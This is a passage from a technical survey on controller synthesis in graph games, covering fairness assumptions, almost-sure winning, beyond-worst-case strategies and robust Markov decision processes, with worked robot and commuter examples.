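A system that carries out its threats can do unnecessary damage. *Most General Winning Secure Equilibria Synthesis in Graph Games* (Nayak and Schmuck, 2024) gives an example in which each player must keep visiting a state of its own and can also send the play to a dead end where both fail. In one secure equilibrium, a player chooses the dead end whenever the play departs from the agreed route. Replacing one component with another that takes a different but harmless route would therefore make both fail.

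Nayak and Schmuck replace the fixed pair of strategies with a pair of new specifications. Let $\psi_i$ mean that player $i$ never chooses the dead end. In the example, the new specifications are

$$\psi_1 \wedge (\psi_2 \to \varphi_1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \psi_2 \wedge (\psi_1 \to \varphi_2)$$

Each player can satisfy its new specification whatever the other does. Any two components that satisfy these new specifications also satisfy $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ together, so separate teams can build and replace them without agreeing on a route. The method does not require the finished components to be rational. For parity objectives, the algorithm takes exponential time and may miss a solution that exists.

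This method does not work for the stricter repeater, because the beacon can make it fail while still meeting its own goal. The two therefore have no secure equilibrium in which both succeed. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* drops the equilibrium requirement and finds independently realizable specifications whenever the players could succeed by cooperating. Such a contract could require the beacon to flash at every second step. The designer must be able to impose this requirement on the beacon, which is possible if the beacon is a component under development but not if it is an independent agent.

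If the agents are independent, the designer can assume they are rational for some requirements and demand that the remaining requirements hold in every environment. For example, a peer on the network could rely on other peers' self-interest for its downloads but still have to protect its private files from peers that behave irrationally.

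## Fairness assumptions and random environments

Many environments, such as a gripper that sometimes drops a block or a network that sometimes loses a packet, have no goal, so a controller that keeps trying should eventually succeed. An unrestricted adversary, however, can make every attempt fail. Designers exclude this behaviour either by assuming that the environment is fair or by assigning probabilities to its moves and requiring success with probability one.

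### Fair plays and random plays

Strong transition fairness is the condition that Chatterjee and colleagues placed on their fair edges: a play that keeps returning to an edge's source must keep taking the edge. Later papers call such edges live. For a set $L$ of live edges, the assumption in LTL is

$$\alpha = \bigwedge_{(v,v') \in L} \big(GF v \to GF(v \wedge X v')\big)$$

The system wins the fair game for an objective $\varphi$ if it has a winning strategy for $\alpha \to \varphi$. In the delivery robot's game, the robot wins by waiting if the edge from the door to the bay is live, because an operator who keeps the door shut forever violates $\alpha$.

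Each part of $\alpha$ has the form $GF a \to GF b$, which GR(1) cannot express as an assumption. But $\alpha$ restricts only the environment's own moves, so the environment can always satisfy it, and the system cannot win by making it false.

In the probabilistic version, some states are random, and a play that reaches one follows each outgoing edge with a fixed probability. A system strategy wins almost surely if the play satisfies $\varphi$ with probability one, whatever any remaining adversary does. If the door opens with probability $p > 0$ at each step, the play in which it never opens still exists, but the probability that the door stays shut for $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

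### Why only the support matters

Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness*, prove that the two versions have the same winning region. The graph must be finite, every edge from a random state must become live, and the objective must be a condition on the graph's states, such as a parity condition. The region depends only on the support of the probabilities, meaning the set of edges with positive probability. For example, a door that opens nine times in ten gives the same region as one that opens once in a million attempts. The fair-edge algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues relied on such an equivalence to replace fair choices with random ones.

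The reason is easiest to see when every environment state is random and the system uses a memoryless strategy. Fixing the strategy leaves one outgoing edge at each system state. In the remaining graph, a bottom strongly connected component is a set of states that can all reach one another and that no edge leaves.

A random play enters one of these components with probability one, because every state has a path to a component and the play has infinitely many chances to follow such a path. Once inside, it visits every state of the component infinitely often for the same reason.

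A fair play does the same without probabilities. Let $U$ be the set of states that it visits infinitely often. Fairness requires the play to take every outgoing edge of an environment state in $U$ infinitely often, so all of that state's successors are also in $U$. A system state in $U$ has only one successor left, which must also be in $U$. Since no edge leaves $U$ and the play keeps moving between all its states, $U$ is a bottom strongly connected component.

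A parity condition depends only on which states are visited infinitely often. A random play reaches each reachable component with positive probability, and for each one there is a fair play that ends up in it. The strategy therefore wins almost surely if and only if it wins on every fair play, and both hold exactly when every reachable component satisfies the parity condition. The argument also covers reachability objectives if the play stays at the target once it arrives.

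If an adversary controls some of the other states, the proof instead uses end components, which are strongly connected sets of states that no random edge leaves and in which the adversary can choose to stay.

### Algorithms for fair games

Banerjee and colleagues take the standard fixed-point algorithms and replace the operator $\mathrm{Pre}$ in certain places with an "almost sure" version, which takes two sets:

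$$\mathrm{Apre}(Y,X) = \mathrm{Pre}(X) \cup \{v : v \text{ has a live edge into } X \text{ and all its edges stay in } Y\}$$

The second part adds environment states where the system can afford to wait. A live edge offers progress, and until the environment takes it, the play remains in $Y$. For reaching a target $T$, the winning region of the fair game is

$$\nu Y.\ \mu X.\ T \cup \mathrm{Apre}(Y,X)$$

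In the robot's game, $Y$ starts as the set of all states. The bay enters $X$ first. The landing enters next, as before. The door enters in the same round because its live edge leads to the bay and its other edge returns to the door. The lift and the hall enter in the following round, so the robot now wins from every state.

The outer fixed point matters if the environment can do lasting damage. Suppose the door can also jam, which leaves the robot stuck for good. In the first pass the door enters $X$ as before, but the jammed state never does, so it drops out of $Y$. In the second pass the door no longer qualifies because one of its edges leaves $Y$. The region shrinks to the bay, the landing, the lift and the hall, the same as against an unrestricted operator. Fairness does not help at this door because the operator can jam it on the robot's first visit, before the assumption constrains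 the operator's choices.

The same substitution works for most standard objectives. In the GR(1) formula, for example, $\mathrm{Pre}(Y)$ becomes $\mathrm{Apre}(Z,Y)$, and the bound stays at $O(mnN^2)$ symbolic steps for $m$ assumptions, $n$ guarantees and $N$ states. The system can still falsify the GR(1) assumptions $GF p_i$, because only the live edges are beyond its influence.

The speedup is largest for Rabin objectives. A Rabin objective lists $k$ pairs of sets, and a play satisfies it if, for some pair, the play visits the first set infinitely often and the second only finitely often. An older method turns each of the $\ell$ live edges into an extra pair and takes $O((N+\ell)^{k+\ell+1}(k+\ell)!)$ symbolic steps. The new method takes $O(N^{k+2}k!)$, regardless of the number of live edges. With one pair and ten live edges, the exponent falls from 12 to 3, compared with 2 when there is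 no fairness assumption.

Banerjee and colleagues implemented the algorithm in a tool called Fairsyn. On randomly generated games with more than four live edges, a version that used the older method never finished within two hours. They also synthesized a resource manager for a network protocol with three threads and two queues, assuming that the scheduler and the threads are fair. The largest instance had 87 million states and 90 million live edges, and Fairsyn solved it in 203 seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores and 1.5 terabytes of memory. The protocol can deadlock when both queues are full and a failed transmission has to go back into one of them. The synthesized manager prevents this by keeping new packets out of the broadcast queue while the output queue is full.

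### A fair sequence that chance would rule out

Fairness and chance come apart when the objective depends on the order of events. The difference caused mistakes in research on planning, where an agent chooses actions that can each have several outcomes. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, separate two assumptions that earlier papers had treated as one:

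- **State-action fairness:** if the agent takes an action in a state infinitely often, each possible outcome follows infinitely often.
- **Stochastic fairness:** the outcomes have fixed positive probabilities, perhaps unknown, and the agent only has to succeed with probability one.

Their example has three states in a row, $l$, $m$ and $r$. The agent has only one action. From either end it leads to the middle, and from the middle it leads to either end. Starting at $l$, the environment can produce the sequence

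$$l,\ m,\ r,\ m,\ l,\ m,\ r,\ m,\ \dots$$

This sequence is state-action fair, because both moves from $m$ occur infinitely often. Suppose the goal is $F(l \wedge XX l)$, which requires a visit to $l$ and a second visit exactly two steps later. The sequence never contains $l, m, l$, so the agent fails. A random walk contains it with probability one, since each departure from $l$ gives a new chance of coming straight back.

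In general, a random environment eventually produces every finite pattern of transitions that keeps having a chance to occur, but a fair environment only has to produce every such single transition. Fairness therefore restricts the environment less than randomness does. Neither assumption is always the better model. A scheduler that serves two clients strictly in turn is fair to both, but a controller that waits for the same client to be served twice in a row will wait forever. Modeling this scheduler as random would lead to the false conclusion that the wait eventually ends.

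The example doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because the goal is not a condition on which of the three states recur. To turn it into one, an algorithm combines the domain with an automaton that remembers what has happened so far. In this product, the middle state splits in two:

| Product state | Possible next states | What the alternating sequence does |
|---|---|---|
| $m$, just after $l$ | $l$ (goal reached), $r$ | always goes to $r$ |
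| $m$, just after $r$ | $l$, $r$ | always goes to $l$ |

If fairness applies to the product's transitions, the alternating sequence is no longer fair, because it never takes the edge from the first state to the goal. This removes the difference between fairness and chance. But the assumption is now stronger, because it requires the environment to vary its choice separately in each remembered situation. Random choices satisfy this with probability one, but an environment that is fair only in the original domain may not.

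Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2013), De Giacomo and Rubin (2018) and Camacho and McIlraith (2019) overlooked this change in their algorithms. They stated the problem for state-action fairness, built the product, and then assumed fairness in the product. The method finds a correct policy whenever one exists, but it may return an incorrect one otherwise. Aminof and colleagues show that no choice of automaton avoids this error in general. The same reduction is correct under stochastic fairness.

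The agent's own memory can cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent's goal is to reach an exit that it can take from $l$. One policy takes the exit only if the agent was also at $l$ two steps earlier. This policy succeeds with probability one but fails on the alternating sequence, which is still fair. The winning region is the same under both assumptions, because the agent could take the exit on its first visit to $l$. Banerjee and colleagues state that the two kinds of game also have the same winning strategies, and Aminof and colleagues state an equivalence for reachability goals and all finite-memory policies. The exit example shows that both statements need a restriction, for instance to memoryless strategies.

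### What faithful fairness costs

The correct algorithm for state-action fairness applies the assumption to the original domain. Aminof and colleagues build an automaton that accepts sequences that satisfy the goal or are unfair, with one Rabin pair for each transition of the domain. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal, as it is without any fairness assumption. For a fixed goal, their algorithm takes nondeterministic exponential time in the size of the domain's compact description, and the best lower bound they give is deterministic exponential time.

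*Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (Schmuck, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the same difficulty in games. A client can request or wait, and the environment answers each request with a grant or a delay. The edge from a request to a grant is live, and the client's goal is for two successive requests to succeed. The environment can alternate grants and delays forever, as in the sequence above.

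When the algorithm adds memory to the game, the live edge splits into two copies. Making both copies live would force the environment to grant twice in a row, which the original assumption does not require. A live group preserves the original assumption because it only requires the environment to take at least one of the copies infinitely often. With live groups, even reachability games are NP-complete. Schmuck and colleagues also show that every game with live groups can arise from such a product, so the product's structure does not make the problem easier.

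| Assumption | What the environment must do | Reachability | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live edge | take the edge infinitely often if its source recurs | polynomial | quasi-polynomial |
| Co-live edge | take the edge only finitely often | polynomial | quasi-polynomial |
| Live group | take some edge of the group infinitely often if any of their sources recurs | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Parity games with live and co-live edges can be solved in quasi-polynomial time, which grows slightly faster than any polynomial. The best known bound for parity games without assumptions is also quasi-polynomial, so these edges add little to the known time bound. A co-live edge can express that a robot's attempts fail only finitely often. Under this condition, the controllers of Conner's team, which retry failed attempts, reach their goals.

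A designer who believes that the environment is random can therefore attach live edges to the product, which takes less computation than using live groups. Live groups are still necessary if the designer knows only that each outcome keeps occurring.

### Goals that must be finished

Planners often write goals in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite sequences, because a task such as delivering a parcel ends at some point. The assumptions still have to describe infinite sequences, since there may be no fixed limit on how many steps the task takes. Translating both goals and assumptions into ordinary LTL would work, but it brings back the computationally intensive conversion to a deterministic automaton over infinite sequences.

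*LTLf Synthesis with Fairness and Stability Assumptions* (Zhu, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) avoids this conversion for two kinds of assumption, fairness ($GF\beta$) and stability ($FG\beta$), where $\beta$ is a condition on the inputs alone. The environment can satisfy either one, whatever the agent does. The algorithm converts the goal into a deterministic automaton over finite sequences and solves a game on its states. Under $GF\beta$, the agent wins a play if it reaches an accepting state or if $\beta$ is false from some point on. Two nested fixed points are enough to find the winning region. In tests, this method solved more problems than standard LTL synthesis and took less time.

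The assumption $GF\beta$ requires only that one chosen condition recurs, not every outcome, and it does not constrain where the agent is when that happens. Suppose a robot has to return to its charger at every second step. An operator who opens the door only while the robot is charging satisfies $GF\,\text{open}$, but the robot never gets through. A live edge at the door rules this out because it requires the operator to open the door infinitely often while the robot is there.

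### Continuous states

All these definitions depend on there being finitely many edges. A robot's position is described by one or more real numbers, and wind can push it to any point in a region. Each point has probability zero, so the robot almost surely never lands on it. A requirement that every possible next position occur infinitely often would be impossible to satisfy.

*Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies fairness to small regions instead. These regions are the balls with rational centre coordinates and rational radii, of which there are countably many. A ball is enabled at a step if it lies within the set of possible next states. A play is topologically fair if every ball enabled infinitely often contains the next state at infinitely many of those steps. If every state is an isolated point and the points replace the balls,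 this becomes an ordinary fairness condition.

Random plays are topologically fair with probability one under every controller in systems where the next state is a function of the current state and the control input, plus an independent disturbance with a positive density on a bounded set. Whenever a given ball is enabled, the disturbance hits it with at least some fixed positive probability, so a ball that is enabled infinitely often is almost surely hit infinitely often. This holds for all the balls at once because the collection of balls is countable.

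A controller that wins on all topologically fair plays therefore wins almost surely, which gives an order for the three winning regions:

$$\text{adversarial} \subseteq \text{fair} \subseteq \text{almost-sure}$$

Both inclusions can be strict. For the first, let the next state be any number between $-1$ and 1, whatever the current state, and let the target be the interval from 0 to 0.5. An adversary can choose $-1$ forever, but a fair environment cannot, because some ball inside the target is enabled at every step.

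The second difference does not arise on finite graphs with conditions on their states. Take a random walk that starts at 0, with steps drawn uniformly between $-0.1$ and 0.5, and a target from 0.5 to 2. The walk reaches the target with probability one, because its average step of 0.2 moves it to the right in the long run and its steps are too short to jump over the target. But the play that always takes the step $-0.1$ moves left forever and never reaches the target. This play is still fair, because no ball remains enabled.

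The support of the probabilities no longer determines who wins. If the steps came from the same interval but were mostly close to $-0.1$, the average could be negative, and the walk would then miss the target with positive probability. No fairness condition that depends only on the possible steps can distinguish the two walks.

For the objective of reaching a target without leaving a safe set, Nazeri and colleagues give a fixed point with the same form as in the finite case. Every possible next state must be in $Y$, and at least one must be in the interior of $X$. The result is exactly the fair winning region if the safe set is bounded, the dynamics are regular enough, and the iteration terminates.

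They tested this on a vehicle controlled through its acceleration, with a disturbance larger than the target. An adversary can then always keep the vehicle from entering the target, so the adversarial region contains only the target. The fair region covers a substantial part of the safe set. An earlier method, which divides the space into a grid and solves a finite fair game, recovered 97.6% of the fair region with a grid of 45 by 45 cells, nothing with 50 by 50, and 97.5% with 55 by 55. The 50 by 50 grid failed because none of its cells fitted entirely inside the target.

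### No bound on the waiting time

Neither fairness nor almost-sure winning limits how long success takes. Suppose the arbiter may not grant right after a cancellation, and the client cancels with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of everything else. An arbiter that grants whenever its rules allow answers every request with probability one, but it waits an average of $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$ steps for a step without a cancellation. About one wait in twenty is longer than 3,000 steps, and about one in a thousand is longer than 6,900.

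No deadline is guaranteed to be met, because the chance of waiting more than $d$ steps is $0.999^d$, which is never zero. Raising the probability of cancellation to 0.999999 increases the average wait to a million steps, but the winning region and the synthesized controller can stay the same.

A small game can also have a very long expected wait even when no single random event is rare. Suppose a robot has to get through 30 doors in a row, each open with probability one half on every try, and a closed door sends it back to the first. The game has only about 30 states, and the robot reaches the end with probability one. The expected number of tries at individual doors is $2^{31} - 2$, or about 2.1 billion, which would take about 68 years at one try per second.

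Under fairness alone, the average wait may not be finite. A client could cancel for one step before the first gap, two before the second, four before the third, and so on. This client is fair because it leaves infinitely many gaps, but the average wait grows without limit.

A designer who needs an answer in time has to make stronger assumptions. The designer can assume a limit on consecutive cancellations, which gives a worst-case deadline and can be disproved from a log. Alternatively, the designer can use the probabilities themselves and require a short expected wait.

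### When fairness is false

A strategic opponent has no reason to be fair. An attacker who wants to keep a client off the bus will cancel forever, and past gaps between cancellations don't guarantee another. If something, such as a rule, forces the opponent to keep leaving gaps, fairness may be a reasonable assumption. Randomness is still not, because the opponent can choose the order of events to avoid the pattern the controller needs.

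Chance does not guarantee fairness either if the probabilities change. Suppose a worn latch opens on the first attempt with probability 1/4, on the second with 1/9, on the third with 1/16, and so on. Every attempt could succeed, yet the probability that none ever does is

$$\prod_{k=2}^{\infty}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{k^2}\Big) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The argument for fairness requires a fixed positive lower bound on the chance of success, which may not exist if a part wears out. In the extreme case of a permanent fault, such as a burnt-out gripper motor, a policy that keeps trying to pick up the block will try forever.

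Engineers can include such faults in the model, as with the door that jams. The algorithm then excludes the door and sends the robot from the hall to the lift. If they leave the fault out, the algorithm may choose the door even though a safer route exists. In the robot's game with a live edge and no jamming, the door is added to the winning region one round before the lift. The usual strategy moves to a state that was added earlier, so it sends the robot from the hall to the door. If the operator never opens the door, the robot waits forever, although the lift would have taken it from the hall to the bay in at most three moves. To avoid this, a designer can first solve the game against the unrestricted adversary, use the resulting strategy wherever it wins, and rely on fairness only from the remaining states.

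## Combining worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

Many environments are partly hostile and partly random. A rival robot may try to block a delivery robot, while ice in the yard forms at random, and the designer usually has only an estimate of how often the yard is icy. The right model also depends on the decision. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (Randour, 2016) gives the example of a commuter, who should compare average journey times when deciding whether to buy a car or a yearly train pass. On the morning of an important meeting, it makes more sense for the commuter to choose a route that guarantees arriving on time.

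### Adversary and chance in one game

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a game against chance alone. In each state the system picks an action, and the next state follows at random, with known probabilities that depend only on the state and the action. Each step can carry a cost or a reward. The system usually optimizes the expected value of a quantity such as the total cost of reaching a target, the long-run average cost per step, or a discounted sum, in which a reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma < 1$. For each of these objectives, some optimal strategy is memoryless, and linear programming finds one in polynomial time.

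A stochastic game also has an adversary, so each state belongs to the system, the adversary or chance. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) accordingly treats an MDP as a stochastic game with one player. If the objective is to reach a target set $T$, the value of a state $s$ is the highest probability of success that the system can guarantee:

$$\mathrm{val}(s) = \max_{\sigma}\ \min_{\tau}\ \Pr\nolimits_s^{\sigma,\tau}(\text{reach } T)$$

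Here $\sigma$ ranges over the system's strategies and $\tau$ over the adversary's. In the following game, a robot can reach the loading bay by crossing an icy yard or by taking a corridor, where a rival robot either moves aside or forces it back.

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| hall | robot | yard, corridor |
| yard | chance | bay (probability 0.7), ditch (0.3) |
| corridor | rival | bay, hall |
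| bay (target) | – | bay |
| ditch | – | ditch |

The value of a system state is the maximum of its successors' values, the value of an adversary state is the minimum, and the value of a chance state is the average weighted by probability. The bay has value 1 and the ditch 0, so the yard has value 0.7. For the hall $h$ and the corridor $c$, this gives $h = \max(0.7, c)$ and $c = \min(1, h)$. Any $h = c$ between 0.7 and 1 solves these equations. The correct solution is the smallest, 0.7, because the rival can send the robot back from the corridor to the hall every time, so the robot can't rely on the corridor to reach the bay.

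Replacing the rival with chance, or chance with an adversary, changes the answer:

| Model | Value of the hall | Robot's strategy | What the strategy guarantees in the mixed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything hostile | 0 | any | depends on the strategy |
| everything random | 1 | keep trying the corridor | 0 |
| mixed | 0.7 | cross the yard | 0.7 |

The hostile model gives no reason to prefer either route, since an adversary who controls the ice can always put the robot in the ditch. In the random model, the robot wins almost surely by returning to the corridor until the rival steps aside, but a real rival may never do so. The mixed model avoids both problems but still does not distinguish between all good strategies. A robot that tries the corridor once before crossing the yard also has at least a 0.7 probability of arriving, and it is certain to arrive if the rival steps aside.

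Stochastic games are harder to solve than MDPs, and no polynomial-time algorithm for them is known. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) gives a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm. The values of a game satisfy a system of equations, and adding a slight discount makes the solution unique. The discounted equations define a map that turns one list of guesses for the values into a better one. Applying this map repeatedly leads to the solution but can take exponentially many rounds. The new algorithm instead keeps a box that contains the solution and shortens every side by an eighth in each round. To determine which end of a side it can safely cut, it solves problems with half as many unknowns and combines many weak answers by majority vote.

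The result extends to stochastic games with parity objectives and to mean-payoff games, whose objective is a long-run average. OpenAI published quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games at about the same time. Synthesis needs a strategy as well as a value, and *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) shows that knowing the values of a mean-payoff game does not make the strategy easy to find.

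### A hard bound with a good average

*Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) introduced "beyond worst-case" synthesis. A single strategy must meet a hard bound whatever the environment does, and also have a good expected value against a random model of how the environment usually behaves. The hard bound must hold even if the environment makes moves to which the model gives probability zero.

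In one example, a commuter must get to work in less than 60 minutes and would like the expected travel time to be as short as possible.

| Place | Who chooses | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| home | commuter | go to the station (2 min), take the car (1 min), cycle to work (45 min) |
| station | chance | train leaves and reaches work (35 min, probability 0.9), delay (1 min, 0.1) |
| waiting room, after a delay | commuter | wait and return to the station (4 min), go home (1 min) |
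| road | chance | reach work in light traffic (20 min, 0.2), medium (30 min, 0.7) or heavy (70 min, 0.1) |

If $T(\pi)$ is the duration of a play $\pi$, the commuter wants the smallest expected value of $T$ among the strategies with $T(\pi) < 60$ on every play. The main options are:

| Strategy | Expected time | Longest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| car | 33 min | 71 min |
| train, waiting as long as necessary | 37.556 min | unlimited |
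| train, but home and bicycle after three delays | 37.562 min | 59 min |
| bicycle | 45 min | 45 min |

The car is fastest on average but can exceed the bound, while the bicycle is slow but always meets it. The best safe strategy is to try the train and switch to the bicycle after three delays in a row. This happens with probability 0.001, so the fallback adds less than half a second to the expected time compared with waiting for the train indefinitely.

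To find this strategy, the algorithm adds the elapsed time to each state and stops unfolding the game at 60 minutes. It then removes every move after which the environment could make the commuter late. This immediately rules out the car, because heavy traffic could delay it too long. After the third train delay, 13 minutes have passed. Going home and cycling takes another 46 minutes, for a total of 59. If the commuter waits instead and the train is delayed again, 18 minutes will have passed, and cycling would bring the total to 64. Waiting is therefore unsafe after the third delay, although it was safe after the first two. Every remaining strategy meets the bound, so the algorithm can minimize the expected time by solving an ordinary MDP on the remaining game.

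The resulting strategy needs memory because the commuter has to count the delays, whereas optimal strategies for the hard bound alone or the expected value alone do not. The unfolded game grows with the numerical size of the bound, so measuring time in seconds instead of minutes can make the game 60 times as large. This dependence is probably unavoidable because the problem is NP-hard.

A hard bound holds even if the probabilities are wrong. Brenguier and colleagues point out that an MDP strategy loses its guarantee if the statistics behind the model are unreliable. If a strike stops all trains, the commuter who waits indefinitely never gets to work, while the one with the fallback arrives in 59 minutes. The average time still depends on the probabilities, and if the probability of a delay were above about 0.62, cycling from the start would be faster on average.

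A percentile constraint is a weaker alternative that requires a good outcome with a given probability. The commuter who always waits for the train gets to work within 42 minutes with probability 0.99. Such a constraint limits how often the journey takes longer than that, but not how long it can take.

The unfolding method does not work for long-run averages, because there is no obvious finite way to represent all the strategies that meet the bound. In *Expectations or Guarantees?*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014) instead describe a strategy that alternates between two others. Suppose the average reward must be above zero on every play. For $K$ steps, the system follows the strategy with the best expected value and adds up its rewards. If the sum is positive, it starts again. Otherwise, it follows a worst-case strategy for $L$ steps, which is long enough to make up for the loss, and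 then starts again.

As $K$ grows, the probability of a loss falls exponentially, while $L$ has to grow only polynomially. The recovery periods therefore affect the expected average less and less, and it can come as close as desired to the best value achievable without the hard bound. This works in any part of the game where the system can stay whatever the random outcomes and can also enforce the bound against an adversary. Deciding whether a suitable strategy exists is in NP ∩ coNP, the same class as for the hard bound alone. It would take polynomial time if solving mean-payoff games did, so the 2026 algorithms should make it quasi-polynomial.

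### Temporal-logic constraints with expected costs

In synthesis, the hard requirement is usually a temporal-logic formula. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) looks for a controller that satisfies an LTL or parity condition on every play and has the lowest expected average cost against a random environment. The cost could be the power a chip uses or the number of sensors a controller reads at each step.

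Liveness makes this combination difficult. Consider a robot that must recharge infinitely often, a variant of an example by Almagor and colleagues:

- Ordinary work costs 1 per step.
- The robot can request a charging dock. Chance refuses each request with probability 1/2, at a cost of 1, and grants it otherwise, at a cost of 10.
- The robot can plug into a cable permanently. This counts as recharging at every step but costs 10 per step.

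Since a hostile environment could refuse every request, the robot must eventually use the cable if the refusals continue. A finite-memory controller must make it do so after at most $N$ consecutive steps without a grant, for some fixed $N$. A random environment will almost surely produce such a run of refusals eventually, after which the robot incurs a cost of 10 per step forever. Every finite-memory controller that meets the requirement therefore has an expected average cost of 10.

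A controller with unlimited memory can become more patient. In round $i$, it works for $i$ steps and then makes up to $k+i$ requests, using the cable only if they all fail. The probability of ever using the cable is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-(k+i)} = 2^{-k}$$

As the rounds get longer, the cost of the requests becomes negligible, so the expected average cost is at most $1 + 9 \cdot 2^{-k}$. For $k = 10$, this is below 1.01. No controller achieves an expected average cost of exactly 1, because one that never uses the cable violates the requirement on some play, and one that sometimes uses it incurs a cost of 10 per step with positive probability.

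The difficulty disappears if the robot only has to recharge infinitely often with probability one. It can then work for 100 steps, request the dock until it gets a grant, and repeat. This takes finite memory and has an average cost of about 1.09 per step. Requiring success even on plays of probability zero therefore raises the average cost for finite-memory controllers from close to 1 to 10. The stricter requirement is justified if an adversary might control the dock, but not if the refusals are independent coin flips.

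A hard bound on an average avoids this problem because the system can make up a loss in a limited number of steps and then return to the more efficient strategy. By contrast, an attempt to satisfy a liveness property may have to continue forever.

To compute the lowest cost, the algorithm first removes all states from which the system cannot surely satisfy the parity condition. It then looks for sets of states in which the system can stay whatever the random outcomes and in which the highest priority is even. (In Almagor and colleagues' convention, the system wins a play if the highest recurring priority is even.) The algorithm assigns each set the lowest average cost possible inside it, then solves an ordinary MDP to determine which sets the system should aim for. Apart from solving parity games, the algorithm takes polynomial time. For LTL formulas, the problem remains doubly exponential,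 as it is without costs.

### Uncertain probabilities

Designers normally estimate probabilities from data. Suppose the commuter has taken the train 100 times, with 10 delays, but has driven only 20 times, with light traffic on 4 days, medium on 14 and heavy on 2. The estimates match the probabilities in the example, but the estimates for the car are much less certain. The usual 95% confidence intervals are 0.05 to 0.18 for a train delay, 0.06 to 0.44 for light traffic, 0.46 to 0.88 for medium and 0.01 to 0.32 for heavy.

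An interval MDP uses such ranges directly. It is a special case of a robust MDP, in which an adversary, usually called nature, picks the probabilities from a given set and chance then picks the next state. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe how to solve such models by adding a minimization to the usual equation. For rewards $R$, values $V$ and a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions:

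$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ R(s,a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big\}$$

With intervals, the minimum is easy to find. Nature gives every outcome its lower bound, then distributes the remaining probability from the worst outcome to the best, filling each up to its upper bound. For the car, the lower bounds add up to 0.53, which leaves 0.47. Heavy traffic takes 0.31 of this and reaches its limit of 0.32. The other 0.16 goes to medium traffic, which rises to 0.62, and light traffic stays at 0.06. The expected time is then

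$$1 + 0.06 \cdot 20 + 0.62 \cdot 30 + 0.32 \cdot 70 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}$$

| Strategy | Expected time, estimated probabilities | Expected time, worst probabilities in the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| car | 33 min | 43.2 min |
| train, bicycle after three delays | 37.6 min | 38.1 min |
| bicycle | 45 min | 45 min |

The train is now the better choice even without the 60-minute bound, because the commuter knows more about it. The robust figures are only as reliable as the intervals. Each of the four intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true probability, so the chance that at least one misses it could be as high as 20%.

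Interval models can represent environments ranging from purely random to fully adversarial. The model is an ordinary MDP if every interval is a single number, and nature can choose the outcome directly if every interval runs from 0 to 1. Even a small positive lower bound limits nature considerably, because it rules out cases like the worn latch, whose chance of opening tended to zero.

### Independent choices

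The equation above assumes that nature chooses separately for each state-action pair, so its choice for one pair does not limit its choice for another. This property, called rectangularity, is often unrealistic. Suppose a robot has to pass two gates in a row, and an unknown wind direction gives it probability $p$ of passing the first and $1-p$ of passing the second, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. For any single $p$, the chance of passing both is $p(1-p)$, which is at least 0.09. If nature chooses independently, it can give each gate a probability of 0.1, and the chance falls to 0.01. This is a safe estimate, but no possible wind direction makes the chance that low.

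Independence makes the calculation feasible because each state's worst case can be found separately. If nature's choices depend on each other, even evaluating a given strategy is NP-hard in general, and good strategies may need memory. For example, the robot's success at the first gate is evidence that $p$ is high and the second gate will be difficult. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the standard state-by-state method works in general only if nature's choices are independent across states or across state-action pairs.

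If the unknown transition probabilities are independent between states but not between actions in the same state, the agent's guarantee can depend on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing them. In an example by Suilen and colleagues, an agent has two actions that depend on the same unknown number. High values are bad for one action and low values are bad for the other. If nature sees the action before choosing the number, it can hold the agent's expected reward to 55. If nature has to choose first, the expected reward is 75. The agent may then benefit from choosing at random, as a player in matching pennies does.

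Some models allow a limited form of dependence. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes a "lightning does not strike twice" model, in which nature can depart from the expected probabilities in only a limited number of places. This limit resembles the one for $k$-resilient controllers, which tolerate up to $k$ violations in close succession.

Solving the independent case has become easier in theory. In 2025, Grand-Clément and Petrik found convex formulations, but only for an approximation of the problem. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, construct a single linear program that gives the exact value and all optimal memoryless strategies when linear constraints describe the uncertainty. The program has polynomial size for a fixed discount factor $\gamma$. For intervals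 and several other kinds of uncertainty, they also give algorithms whose number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have.

These results do not extend easily to undiscounted objectives, which are more common in reactive synthesis. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards matter more and the bounds get worse. Zhong and Ye show that if an equally compact linear program could be constructed in polynomial time for every $\gamma$, it would also yield a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, and no such algorithm is known.

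## Admissible and best-effort strategies

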